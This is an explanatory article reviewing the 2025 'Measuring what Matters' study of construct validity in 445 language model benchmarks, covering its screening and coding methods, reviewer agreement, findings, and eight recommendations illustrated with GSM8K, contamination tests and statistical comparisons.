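# "Measuring what Matters": the 2025 review of construct validity in language model benchmarks

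## What construct validity is and how the review was carried out

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models (LLMs) in *Measuring what Matters*. A benchmark is a fixed task and a scoring rule used to measure and compare models. The team of 42, led from the Oxford Internet Institute at the University of Oxford, published the review in November 2025, and it appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. They concluded that nearly every benchmark paper had a weakness in at least one of four areas: the definition of what was being measured, the task, the scoring or the claims. Many benchmark scores are therefore weaker evidence about abstract qualities such as reasoning or safety than people assume.

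The team coded what benchmark authors wrote in their papers and ran no models. Their review can therefore show that a paper gives weak support for a claim, but not that the claim is false. Weak support matters because people act on benchmark scores. The Oxford Internet Institute noted in its press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), that benchmarks guide research and competition between models, and that the EU AI Act refers to them in its rules on risk assessment.

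### From psychological tests to benchmarks

Psychologists have long had to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what the makers of a test should investigate before publishing it. The committee's main new idea was construct validity, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains at length. The paper defines a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in test performance. Test makers need to investigate construct validity when they have no fully adequate way to define the attribute, either by an outcome that the test should predict or by an agreed pool of tasks to sample from.

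Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, X also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The first two results fit anxiety, and the lack of correlation with social class and vocational aims counts against ambition. The argument builds on all these findings together, and it depends on a theory of anxiety that predicts which correlations should appear.

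LLM benchmarks are now in the same position. Bean, Hafner and colleagues point out in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that a decade ago AI researchers mostly measured well-defined things, such as accuracy in recognising handwritten digits, and that they now try to measure "reasoning" and "harmlessness". The share of digits a model gets right is almost a direct measure of how well it recognises digits, while a reasoning score is at best indirect evidence of reasoning. The review uses "phenomenon" to mean the ability or property that benchmark makers want to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about that phenomenon.

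Several narrower kinds of validity feed into it. Take a benchmark of short maths problems that its makers present as a measure of mathematical reasoning:

- Face validity: at first sight, the problems look like a test of mathematical reasoning.
- Content validity: the problems cover all the important parts of it, so geometry and proof as well as arithmetic.
- Ecological validity: the problems resemble the maths that people actually bring to a model, such as checking a budget.
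- Predictive validity: a model's score forecasts how well it will do on later mathematical work.
- Convergent validity: models that do well on these problems also do well on other benchmarks of mathematical reasoning.
- Discriminant validity: the scores do not rise and fall with tests of something else, such as recall of historical facts.

Face validity is the easiest kind to check and the least informative. Cronbach and Meehl remark that a column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of hotness, yet the thermometer turned out to be far better than touch. Checking convergent and discriminant validity takes more work because it requires scores from many models on many benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the two as the core of the original idea of construct validity. If MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench all measure mathematical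 reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree.

Convergence alone proves little, though, because benchmarks can agree when they all reward the same unrelated skill. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reports that many widely used safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, which is a failure of discriminant validity. A developer could therefore pass off a more capable model as a safer one. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, researchers cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the first test, the second or the concept itself is at fault.

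### What earlier critics had argued

Researchers had made similar complaints before the review. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that no dataset can measure a "general" ability such as visual or language understanding, because every dataset is finite and somebody chose its contents. (The title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world.) They examined ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks. GLUE's makers started from 30 proposals, gathered informally from colleagues, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

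Raji and colleagues wanted researchers to tie benchmarks to concrete tasks and to study broad abilities by other means, such as audits and error analysis. They did not think that bigger or better "general" benchmarks would help. Deborah Raji is also a co-author of the 2025 review, which adopts the earlier paper's definition of a benchmark but reaches a milder conclusion. Bean and colleagues accept that people will keep benchmarking reasoning, and ask them to define it and defend the measurement. The two papers disagree about whether that is enough for very broad abilities, and a review of existing practice can't settle the question.

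Two other works come closer to the review in method. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices, from design through to maintenance. It found, for instance, that 17 of the 24 offered no easy-to-run script for replicating the published results. Its criteria included whether a benchmark's makers define the tested concept and explain how it translates into a task. But it left out the harder question of whether the approach captures the concept, because that would presumably need in-depth analysis by experts in each field. The 2025 review takes up part of that question with a larger team and many more benchmarks, and it largely leaves out code and maintenance.

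Eriksson and colleagues gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarking, and sorted the complaints into nine groups, one of which was weak construct validity. By default, they left out papers that propose new benchmarks. A collection of critiques shows what can go wrong, often through a close reading of a few cases. One study, for example, examined four fairness benchmarks and found that they did not clearly define "stereotype". Such a collection gives little idea of how common the fault is, whereas Bean and colleagues read the benchmark papers themselves and counted how often it occurred.

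### From phenomenon to claim

To count anything across hundreds of very different benchmarks, the team described each one in the same four steps. Benchmark authors start with a phenomenon, choose a task that should bring it out, apply a metric (the rule that turns responses into a score), and use the score to make a claim about the phenomenon. Turning the abstract phenomenon into a concrete task and metric is called operationalising it. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

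The team published the coded answers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. They show how the scheme applies to less familiar benchmarks, such as SWT-Bench. Its phenomenon is the ability to write software tests that reproduce a reported bug, and the reviewer judged this definition to be widely agreed. The task starts from real bug reports, and the metric checks that a model's test fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code. The phenomenon, task and metric fit together well, though the benchmark's developers acknowledge that every problem uses Python code.

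A benchmark built on negotiation games fared worse. Its title describes it as a measure of "agency" and its main stated motive is alignment, but the reviewer thought it also involved negotiating skill and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe). The reviewer marked the definition as contested and the task and metric as only partly plausible measures, so it is hard to say what a high score is evidence of.

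### How the team chose the papers

Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers in the proceedings of six conferences. They covered three machine learning conferences (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) from 2018 to 2024. They covered three natural language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) only from 2020 to 2024 because some earlier abstracts were unavailable. They kept the 2,189 papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". Many of these only reported results on someone else's benchmark, so the team had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screen the titles and abstracts with three prompts in turn.

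| Step | Papers removed | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Six conference proceedings | | 46,114 |
| Keyword search | 43,925 | 2,189 |
| GPT-4o mini: does the paper create a new benchmark? | 1,251 | 938 |
| GPT-4o mini: does it need more than text and vision? | 92 | 846 |
| GPT-4o mini: is a new benchmark its main purpose? | 324 | 522 |
| Experts apply the inclusion criteria | 77 | 445 |

In the last step, 29 reviewers, matched to papers by expertise, applied four criteria. A paper had to concern what LLMs can do, rather than properties such as their speed or energy use. It had to introduce an empirical benchmark and report LLM results on it. The benchmark had to work with text and vision models, and had to be new or a substantial change to an old one.

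The third prompt was stricter than these criteria. A paper that introduced both a new training method and a new benchmark could meet all four and still be excluded if GPT-4o mini classified its main contribution as technical.

To estimate how many eligible papers the screening had missed, the team drew 50 of the 2,189 papers at random, sorted them by hand and compared the results with the model's. Precision, the share of papers kept by the model that belonged in the review, was 80%, or 8 of 10. Recall, the share of relevant papers that the model kept, was 89%. Recall matters more here because the experts never saw the 1,667 papers that the model removed, but could and did throw out wrong inclusions later.

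Bean and colleagues expected the filter to be "highly effective" because of this check, but the check is too small to justify that confidence. The 89% recall is 8 papers out of 9, which gives a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) of roughly 57% to 98%. Across the whole review, recall of 98% would mean about ten papers were wrongly removed, 89% about 55, and 57% more than 300. The published breakdown of the check also appears inconsistent, since it lists five wrongly removed papers at the first prompt alone but only one overall. Both figures could be right if a later criterion would have excluded the other papers anyway, but the review does not explain this.

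The lost papers may not be a random subset, which could bias the review's percentages. Researchers who present a benchmark as secondary to a new method probably spend less space defending it, and the third prompt was most likely to remove their papers. If so, the sample makes benchmark practice look somewhat better than it is. The check of 50 papers is far too small to test this, and it did not cover papers that the keyword search had already missed.

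### How the team coded them

One reviewer read each included paper and answered the questions in a codebook, which the team had drawn up in advance from earlier work on the kinds of validity. Some questions took free-text answers. Others had fixed options and covered whether the authors define the phenomenon, whether the definition is contested, how they chose the task items (the individual questions or problems), and whether they compare models with people. A second reviewer mapped the answers onto a simpler list for the statistics, and the first reviewer checked the mapping. For 46 randomly chosen papers, two reviewers answered the questions independently, and their overall agreement was moderate.

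The codebook required reviewers to use only what each paper reported. For example, to record whether a dataset included extra information such as topic or difficulty, they had to rely on the paper's description and not look in the dataset. The results can therefore understate the quality of a careful benchmark with a terse paper, or overstate that of a poor benchmark with a fluent defence.

Andrew Bean, the first author, drafted the recommendations after reading 50 of the papers and going through the annotations for all 445. He grouped the recurring problems without deciding on categories beforehand, and several authors then revised the recommendations over five meetings. The recommendations are therefore expert judgement informed by the counts. The team did not test whether benchmarks that follow them predict real-world performance any better.

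### What the sample leaves out

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that, because the review draws on conference proceedings, it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialist venues such as medical journals. The review also excludes benchmarks that need audio or video. It includes nothing published after 2024, so it can't show whether practice has since improved. Only 14 of the 2,189 keyword matches date from 2018 and 2019.

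Each paper also counts once, however many people use its benchmark. The review's percentages therefore describe what authors at these conferences tend to do, and the handful of benchmarks that companies quote when they launch a model could be better or worse. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) write on the project's summary page, also titled *Measuring what matters*, that they reviewed "all 445 recent AI benchmarks in leading AI conferences". The method doesn't support the word "all", because the keyword search and the screening, whose recall is uncertain, may have missed some benchmarks.

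## What the review found, and how firm each finding is

Bean and colleagues give most of their results as shares of the 445 papers. Of these, 18.5% aim to measure reasoning, 8.1% alignment and 5.7% code generation. About seven in ten benchmarks target a general capability, and most of the rest target a specific application. The reviewers' answers to a single question often add up to slightly more than 445 (455 for the question about general capabilities and specific applications). Bean and colleagues don't explain the surplus, but it changes no percentage by more than about two points.

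### Phenomena

Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% define the phenomenon they aim to measure. The reviewers judged 52.2% of those definitions widely agreed and 47.8% contested. ValueBench, which compares what LLMs write with established psychometric categories, uses widely agreed definitions, but benchmarks of "harmlessness" often don't because the term has no single accepted meaning.

A contested definition is a smaller fault than a missing one, because an exact definition of harmlessness, for example, gives readers something to check even if other researchers use the word differently. Only 21.8% of the papers have no definition, but Bean and colleagues wrote in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that "about half" gave no clear definition. That is true only if contested definitions count as unclear.

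The figures on contested definitions are also hard to reconcile. In the codebook summary, the reviewers marked 225 phenomena as contested, 203 as widely agreed and 27 as not defined. Leaving out the undefined ones, 52.6% are contested and 47.4% agreed, almost the reverse of the main text, where 47.8% are contested. The most likely explanation is that the main text covers only papers that define their phenomenon, while the codebook covers all of them. For instance, 166 contested and 181 agreed definitions would give the published percentages. But the authors later apply the 47.8% to all benchmarks, for which the codebook count gives 50.6%.

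The reviewers classed 61.2% of phenomena as composites, made up of several abilities, and 36.5% as a single whole. In AgentBench, for example, the composite "agentic capabilities" includes recognising what a user intends and producing structured output. GameTraversalBenchmark measures a single ability, finding a way across a two-dimensional map. One overall score for a composite may not show which ability the model was weak in. Where the question applied, the reviewers recorded 261 papers that measure the parts separately and 46 that don't.

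### Tasks

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. Dr.Spider is one of them. It asks a model to turn a plain-language question into a working database query, which is something people do at work. The other categories overlap, because one benchmark can contain several kinds of task:

- 32.3% use partly real tasks, such as WebShop's shopping requests, which came from real people but which the model carries out on a mock website.
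- 36.9% use representative tasks, such as SciBench's exam-style science questions.
- 40.7% use constructed tasks, and 28.5% use nothing else. FANToM, for example, tests theory of mind with questions about fictional conversations.

A constructed task isn't necessarily poor. Benchmark designers who write fictional conversations can control exactly what each character knows, which is difficult with real conversations, but they lose some ecological validity.

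Benchmark authors most often wrote new items by hand (43.3% of benchmarks) or reused data from existing benchmarks (42.6%). Human exams and other existing material were a source for 38.2% of benchmarks, and 31.2% include LLM-generated data. Later in the paper, and again on the project's summary page, Bean and colleagues give 38.2% as the share that reuse "previous benchmarks or human exams". That figure is too low, because existing benchmarks alone account for 42.6%.

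The 7.7% figure also changes meaning. It is first the share of benchmarks whose items all come from one other benchmark, and later the share that improve on an older version. These mismatches appear in the November 2025 preprint, which Bean and colleagues had not corrected by February 2026.

Of the papers reviewed, 12.3% chose their benchmark items entirely by convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items are easy to obtain. Another 27.0% combined it with other methods, for a total of 39.3%, although the review's recommendations later give the total as 27.0%. In all, 55.2% of the benchmarks use at least some targeted sampling, in which authors map out the range of possible items and deliberately pick from across it. Random sampling is used in 17.1%.

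Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of convenient items with the AIME, an American school maths competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that people can manage by hand, so the arithmetic in a benchmark built from its questions is always easy, although "mathematical reasoning" doesn't require easy arithmetic. Scores on such a benchmark would not predict how models do with larger numbers, on which LLMs make more mistakes, according to Bean and colleagues.

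The same shortcut does less harm when people take the exam, because a student who understands a method can usually apply it to a longer number. For a model, the harm depends on what the score is used to claim. Success on AIME questions is good evidence that a model can solve AIME questions, but weaker evidence that it can reason mathematically.

### Metrics

Exact matching is by far the most common way to score answers, with 81.3% of the benchmarks using it at least in part and 40.7% using nothing else. Fewer give partial credit (20.9%), have an LLM judge the answers (17.1%) or use human ratings (13.0%). GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is a typical example of a benchmark that uses exact matching.

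The 81.3% figure describes how often benchmarks use exact matching, which is not always a fault. Exact matching suits a maths problem with one right answer. It becomes a confounder when a model solves the problem but loses the mark because of how it presents the answer, and 21.1% of the benchmarks ask for structured formats such as JSON, a strict notation for data.

Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, its score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, so a rival that scores 83% may be no better. Without such a margin, readers can't tell whether a small lead reflects a real difference. The 16.0% includes papers that give error bars but run no test, so the share with a formal test may be lower. The authors later blur this distinction by writing that 16.0%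 "conducted any statistical testing".

### Claims

Bean and colleagues report that just over half of the papers (53.4%) offer evidence that their benchmark is valid. For DA-Code, a benchmark of data science programming, the evidence is its use of real-world tasks, which were meant to make the problems reflect actual coding. "Evidence" may be too strong a word for what some of the other papers offer. The codebook question was whether authors "directly address the question of construct validity", and a paragraph of argument could be enough for a yes.

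About a third of the papers (32.4%) compare models with people. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether a score of 60% is poor or close to what a person would manage. A similar share (35.2%) compare their results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena.

"Measuring what Matters" also reports that 31.2% of papers compare their results with a more realistic setting, but by the codebook counts only 23 papers, about 5%, made such a comparison. The 31.2% seems to include another 119 benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic. Those 119 are more than a quarter of the sample, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks. Both findings could be correct if the reviewers counted partly real tasks as realistic.

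One result favourable to benchmark authors appears in the codebook but not in the main text. The reviewers judged the claims consistent with the scope of the authors' own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. Few authors in this sample openly made claims broader than their definitions. Problems with the definition itself or the choice of task were more common.

A chart in the paper combines five of the codebook questions and shades the benchmarks that follow best practice on all five. The text gives no number for that group, only the conclusion that nearly every paper had some weakness. If the use of statistics is one of the five, at most 16.0% can have met them all. But that share could be low even if most papers met each condition. For example, if 70% met each one, independently of the others, only 17% would meet all five.

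### How often two reviewers agreed

Most of these percentages rest on one person's reading of each paper. When two people independently coded 46 of the papers, they agreed 68.1% of the time on average across 30 questions. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people guessing on a yes-or-no question will agree about half the time.

Bean and colleagues corrected for luck with a measure called the Brennan–Prediger kappa. It assumes that someone who guesses picks each of the k possible answers equally often, so that two guessers agree 1/k of the time. If Po is the observed share of agreement, then:

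kappa = (Po − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. In 53.66% of cases, the reviewers agreed on whether a paper defines its phenomenon. Guessing between two possible answers would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.5366 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.073, the lowest of the 30 questions.

The assumption about guessing is generous here, because the answer to this question was yes for 78.2% of papers across the whole review. Two people who each answered yes at random 78% of the time would agree on about 66% of papers, which is higher than the reviewers' rate of agreement.

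The sample is also small. Nearly all the agreement rates are consistent with a sample of 41 papers rather than 46 (53.66% is 22 of 41), probably because at least one reviewer had excluded the other five. The kappa for agreement on definitions is 0.073, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.23 to 0.36, so agreement could be fair or non-existent.

| Finding | Share of papers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
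| Compares models with people | 32.4% | 0.610 |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% | 0.561 |
| Uses exact matching at least in part | 81.3% | 0.512 |
| Has a composite phenomenon | 61.2% | 0.378 |
| Has a contested definition | 47.8% of definitions | 0.317 |
| Offers evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 0.220 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.146 |
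| Relies only on convenience sampling | 12.3% | 0.122 |
| Defines its phenomenon | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or tests | 16.0% | not reported |

Each kappa measures agreement on a whole codebook question, such as how a benchmark's authors chose its items, rather than on the single answer shown in the table. The mean over all 30 questions is 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. Simple factual questions, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available (0.939), raise the mean.

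The agreement value for sampling is low even though the test was lenient. Reviewers could tick several sampling methods, and the team counted two reviewers as agreeing if more than 30% of the methods ticked by either were ticked by both. Suppose one reviewer ticks "targeted" and "criterion" (selection by a fixed rule), and the other ticks "targeted" and "convenience". They share one method out of three, or 33%, so they count as agreeing, although only one of them ticked convenience sampling. The 12.3% and 27.0% figures therefore have very weak support.

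The test seems to have been stricter for the realism of the task. Reviewers could again choose several answers, but the team lists this question among those that require an exact match, so some of the disagreement behind the 0.146 may be only partial.

A high kappa can also mislead. Kappa is 0.854 for the question of whether claims fit the authors' definition, but the reviewers answered yes about 96% of the time. Two people who said yes that often at random would agree on about 92% of papers, and the reviewers agreed on 93%. The reviewers clearly thought such overclaiming was rare, but the figures don't show that they could agree on which papers contained it.

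The 78.2% figure for definitions could have been very different with other reviewers, because it depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Among the 41 papers, the share counted as defining their phenomenon would be 46 percentage points higher if one reviewer's yes were enough than if both had to say yes. Disagreement about individual papers doesn't distort every percentage this way, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

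Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers were less consistent on questions that call for interpretation, such as task realism and sampling, and suggest that the codebook needed better definitions there. They also accept that having so few reviewers per paper made the reviews less robust. Even so, they conclude that the agreement figures support the overall reliability of the coding, and they don't mention that the question about definitions had the lowest agreement. An average over 30 questions is little help to a reader who wants to rely on one with low agreement.

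The human baseline figure is fairly firm, because a paper either reports human results or it doesn't, and the reviewers mostly agreed. The figures for exact matching and reused data have moderate support. The 16.0% figure for statistics has no agreement score, probably because reviewers answered that question in their own words. But error bars and tests are easy to spot, and for the true share to reach half, the reviewers would have had to miss them in more than a third of all papers.

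If 84% of papers lack any statistical comparison, that alone is nearly enough to support the general conclusion, because most papers then have at least one weakness, however unreliable the reviewers' other answers are. But missing statistics leave readers unsure whether one model really beat another, which is a different question from what the score measures. The reviewers often disagreed about what they had read on the questions closest to construct validity: what the phenomenon is, whether the items represent it, and whether the authors defend the link.

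## The eight recommendations and the checklist, with a worked example

Bean and colleagues based eight recommendations on the weaknesses they had counted, each with a short checklist for benchmark developers. They applied the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of roughly 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to work out how many pages he writes in a year (the answer is 624). They chose GSM8K because it is popular and because its developers had followed many, though not all, of the recommendations in simple ways.

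### Define the phenomenon

Benchmark authors should define the phenomenon precisely, state which aspects they leave out and measure any component skills separately. Where researchers disagree about a term, Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what doesn't count. For instance, repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. Without a definition, readers supply their own meaning of "reasoning" and may draw a broader conclusion than the score supports. A definition takes little work to write, but measuring the components separately requires enough questions on each one.

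GSM8K's developers describe it as a set of basic arithmetic problems useful for probing informal reasoning, which makes both the phenomenon and the task clear. They also attribute its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a model that gets James's letters wrong may have misread the question or planned the calculation badly. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much of each skill it requires.

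### Measure only the phenomenon

A model can fail a reasoning question because it lacks some background fact, loses track of long instructions or breaks a strict answer format. Authors should control for these confounders, test how much the format matters and check any software that extracts answers from responses. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong gives the example of a grader that expects "4" and rejects "4.00". The usual remedies are to test the confounding skill separately or to let the model retry when only the format was wrong, and both require extra runs. Adjusting a score for missing knowledge also requires an assumption about how knowledge and reasoning combine.

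The obvious confounder in GSM8K is arithmetic, since a model can plan a solution correctly and then multiply incorrectly. The developers gave their own model a calculator, but other people who run the benchmark may not, in which case their scores aren't comparable. Bean and colleagues would have the model answer with an expression such as 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 and let the scoring software calculate the result.

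Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found two more confounders when they tested models on GSM8K with a standard software package. Its default limit on response length cut some models off mid-solution, so the researchers raised the limit from 256 tokens (words or word fragments) to 1,000. The software also took the last number in a response as the answer, and so marked some correct solutions wrong. When people extracted the answers by hand for a subset of models, the findings hardly changed.

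### Build a representative dataset

Bean and colleagues ask benchmark developers to sample questions from the full range of possible questions, verify their quality, and include variations known to cause LLMs to make errors. They prefer random sampling, or stratified sampling, which draws from each category in turn. A small, well-sampled benchmark can be more valid and cheaper to run than a large one.

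GSM8K's writers worked from varied starting prompts, and people tested the problems before release. Zhang and colleagues still noticed a few probable errors, in which the answer should be a positive whole number but is not.

Such errors are common in other benchmarks too, and finding them takes a lot of work. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 academic subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, researchers rechecked 5,700 of these questions by hand to produce a corrected subset, MMLU-Redux. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed.

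Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried a cheaper method, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and picked out the 69 on which all 12 models chose the same answer but the official key was different. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that they could resolve, and the models' answer was right in 61. One question was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The key's answer was that both fall, but the models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

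Unanimous disagreement is therefore a good sign of a bad key, but it misses many bad keys. It caught only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different automatic method, which caught between two and four of nine known flaws, though nine is a very small sample. Authors who use models to check their questions will still need people to check the ones that the models don't flag.

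Adding the 29 new errors to the 85 old ones gives at least 114 wrong keys, about 2% of the questions that Yue and Vance used. That error rate matters little when models score 60%, but it matters a good deal when the best models are a point or two apart near the top. Wrong keys don't always change the ranking. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 answer keys and flagged 125. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two or three points and left the order of the 12 models almost unchanged. But these verdicts came from a language model, and clinicians haven't reviewed them yet. The problem can also be much worse. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) found that 43.2% of 1,682 multiple-choice coding questions had no uniquely correct answer. One question had two identical choices, only one of which was marked correct.

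For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues would also add reworded versions of the questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, show how much this can reveal. Google's benchmark has 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. The five best models get 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average falls to 85.8% when they have to be right across repeated tries and related versions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 92.4% on this stricter measure.

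Some of that fall is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also not a representative sample of easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The benchmark is good for finding weak spots, but its failure rates probably overstate how often models fail on everyday simple questions.

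### Acknowledge the limits of reused data

A benchmark built on an existing dataset inherits its faults. Some MMLU questions, for example, have wrong answer keys, and models may already have seen the questions in training. Bean and colleagues therefore prefer new data. Researchers who reuse a dataset should say so, report its strengths and weaknesses, explain what they changed and why, and compare results on the old and new versions.

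Documenting the flaws in reused questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it doesn't fix the flaws. *From Small to Large*, for example, reports that MedBullets, a set of medical questions it reuses, contains ten pairs of questions with identical wording, and that four of those pairs also have identical answer choices. It keeps the duplicates, but readers can allow for them because the paper discloses them. GSM8K avoids the problem of reused questions because its developers wrote it from scratch.

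### Prepare for contamination

If a benchmark's questions, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark authors to test for this, to keep some questions private, and to find out whether the benchmark's source material is likely to be in common training data. For GSM8K, they recommend a private set and a canary string, a unique piece of text that model developers can search for in their training data. However, outsiders can't check private questions for errors.

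Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested GSM8K for contamination by writing GSM1k, a closely matched benchmark that no model could have seen. They showed human writers three GSM8K problems at a time and asked them to write new ones of similar difficulty without help from LLMs. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person had to reach the same answer, and 1,375 of those passed a further audit. The team then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

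The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the team checked that in several ways:

- They showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Another 14 people solved 4.07 GSM8K problems on average in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- Two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data dates from before GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

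GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a lower score on it. Some models scored up to 8% lower. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, hardly dropped. Even the models that dropped could often solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still got more than half of them right.

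Bean and colleagues oversimplify this study when they summarise it as showing significant drops that probably indicate contamination. The drops were confined to some model families, and Zhang and colleagues argue that contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They measured how probable each model made the exact text of GSM8K, as a rough sign of whether that text was in its training data. Models that gave it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36, and one model with a large drop gave the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on it, for instance by training on similar problems or choosing the model version that scores best.

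A model with only a small drop may still have been trained on the questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not the problems were in their training data.

These results describe models from mid-2024, and findings about LLMs date quickly. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reports that Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 well-known findings and that most had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 because they expected school maths to be too easy by then to tell models apart. Researchers still write new questions and keep most of them private. Kelly and colleagues, for example,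 released only about 20% of theirs. Because their prompts were newly written, the near-perfect single-try scores can't come from memorising them. But their benchmark has no older public counterpart, so it can't show how much contamination inflates scores on other benchmarks.

### Use statistics to compare models

The checklist calls for a justified sample size and for a margin of uncertainty on every main score. Suppose that model A answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 168, a lead of 4 percentage points for B. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of the chance error in it) would be:

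√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

The four-point gap is too small to separate the models at the 95% level, which requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, or 7.5 points here.

That calculation throws information away, because both models answered the same questions. Suppose the results break down like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 148 | 12 |
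| A wrong | 20 | 20 |

The gap comes entirely from the 32 questions on which only one model was right. A paired comparison uses this:

√(20 + 12 − (20 − 12)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

The 4-point gap is still too small to tell the models apart, because it would now have to reach 5.5 points. B could plausibly be anything from 1.5 points worse than A to 9.5 points better. If the models disagreed at the same rate, a benchmark would need about 780 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point gap (80% statistical power).

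Bean and colleagues concede that confidence intervals may sometimes be too expensive. This is true of repeated runs with costly models, but both calculations above need only one run per model. The paired calculation also needs a record of which questions each model got right, so readers can do it only if that record is public.

GSM8K's developers compared models over several runs and reported standard deviations. Bean and colleagues credit them for this and for using a large sample, which they consider justified by the variety of the questions. This is a little generous, because variety helps make the questions representative but doesn't show how small a difference between models the benchmark can detect. Variation between runs also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

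When a benchmark uses human ratings, its authors should also describe who the raters are, try to reduce bias in recruiting them and report how much they disagree. People differ about what counts as harmful, for example, and an average rating doesn't show that.

### Analyse the errors

Reading the wrong answers can reveal whether a benchmark measures what it should. It supports a reasoning test's validity if models fail because they reason badly, but if they fail because of the format, its developers should change the test. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation of dangerous capabilities in which researchers ran the tasks many times and found that the highest scores came from responses the models rarely produced, which means the models were able to complete the tasks but unlikely to do so.

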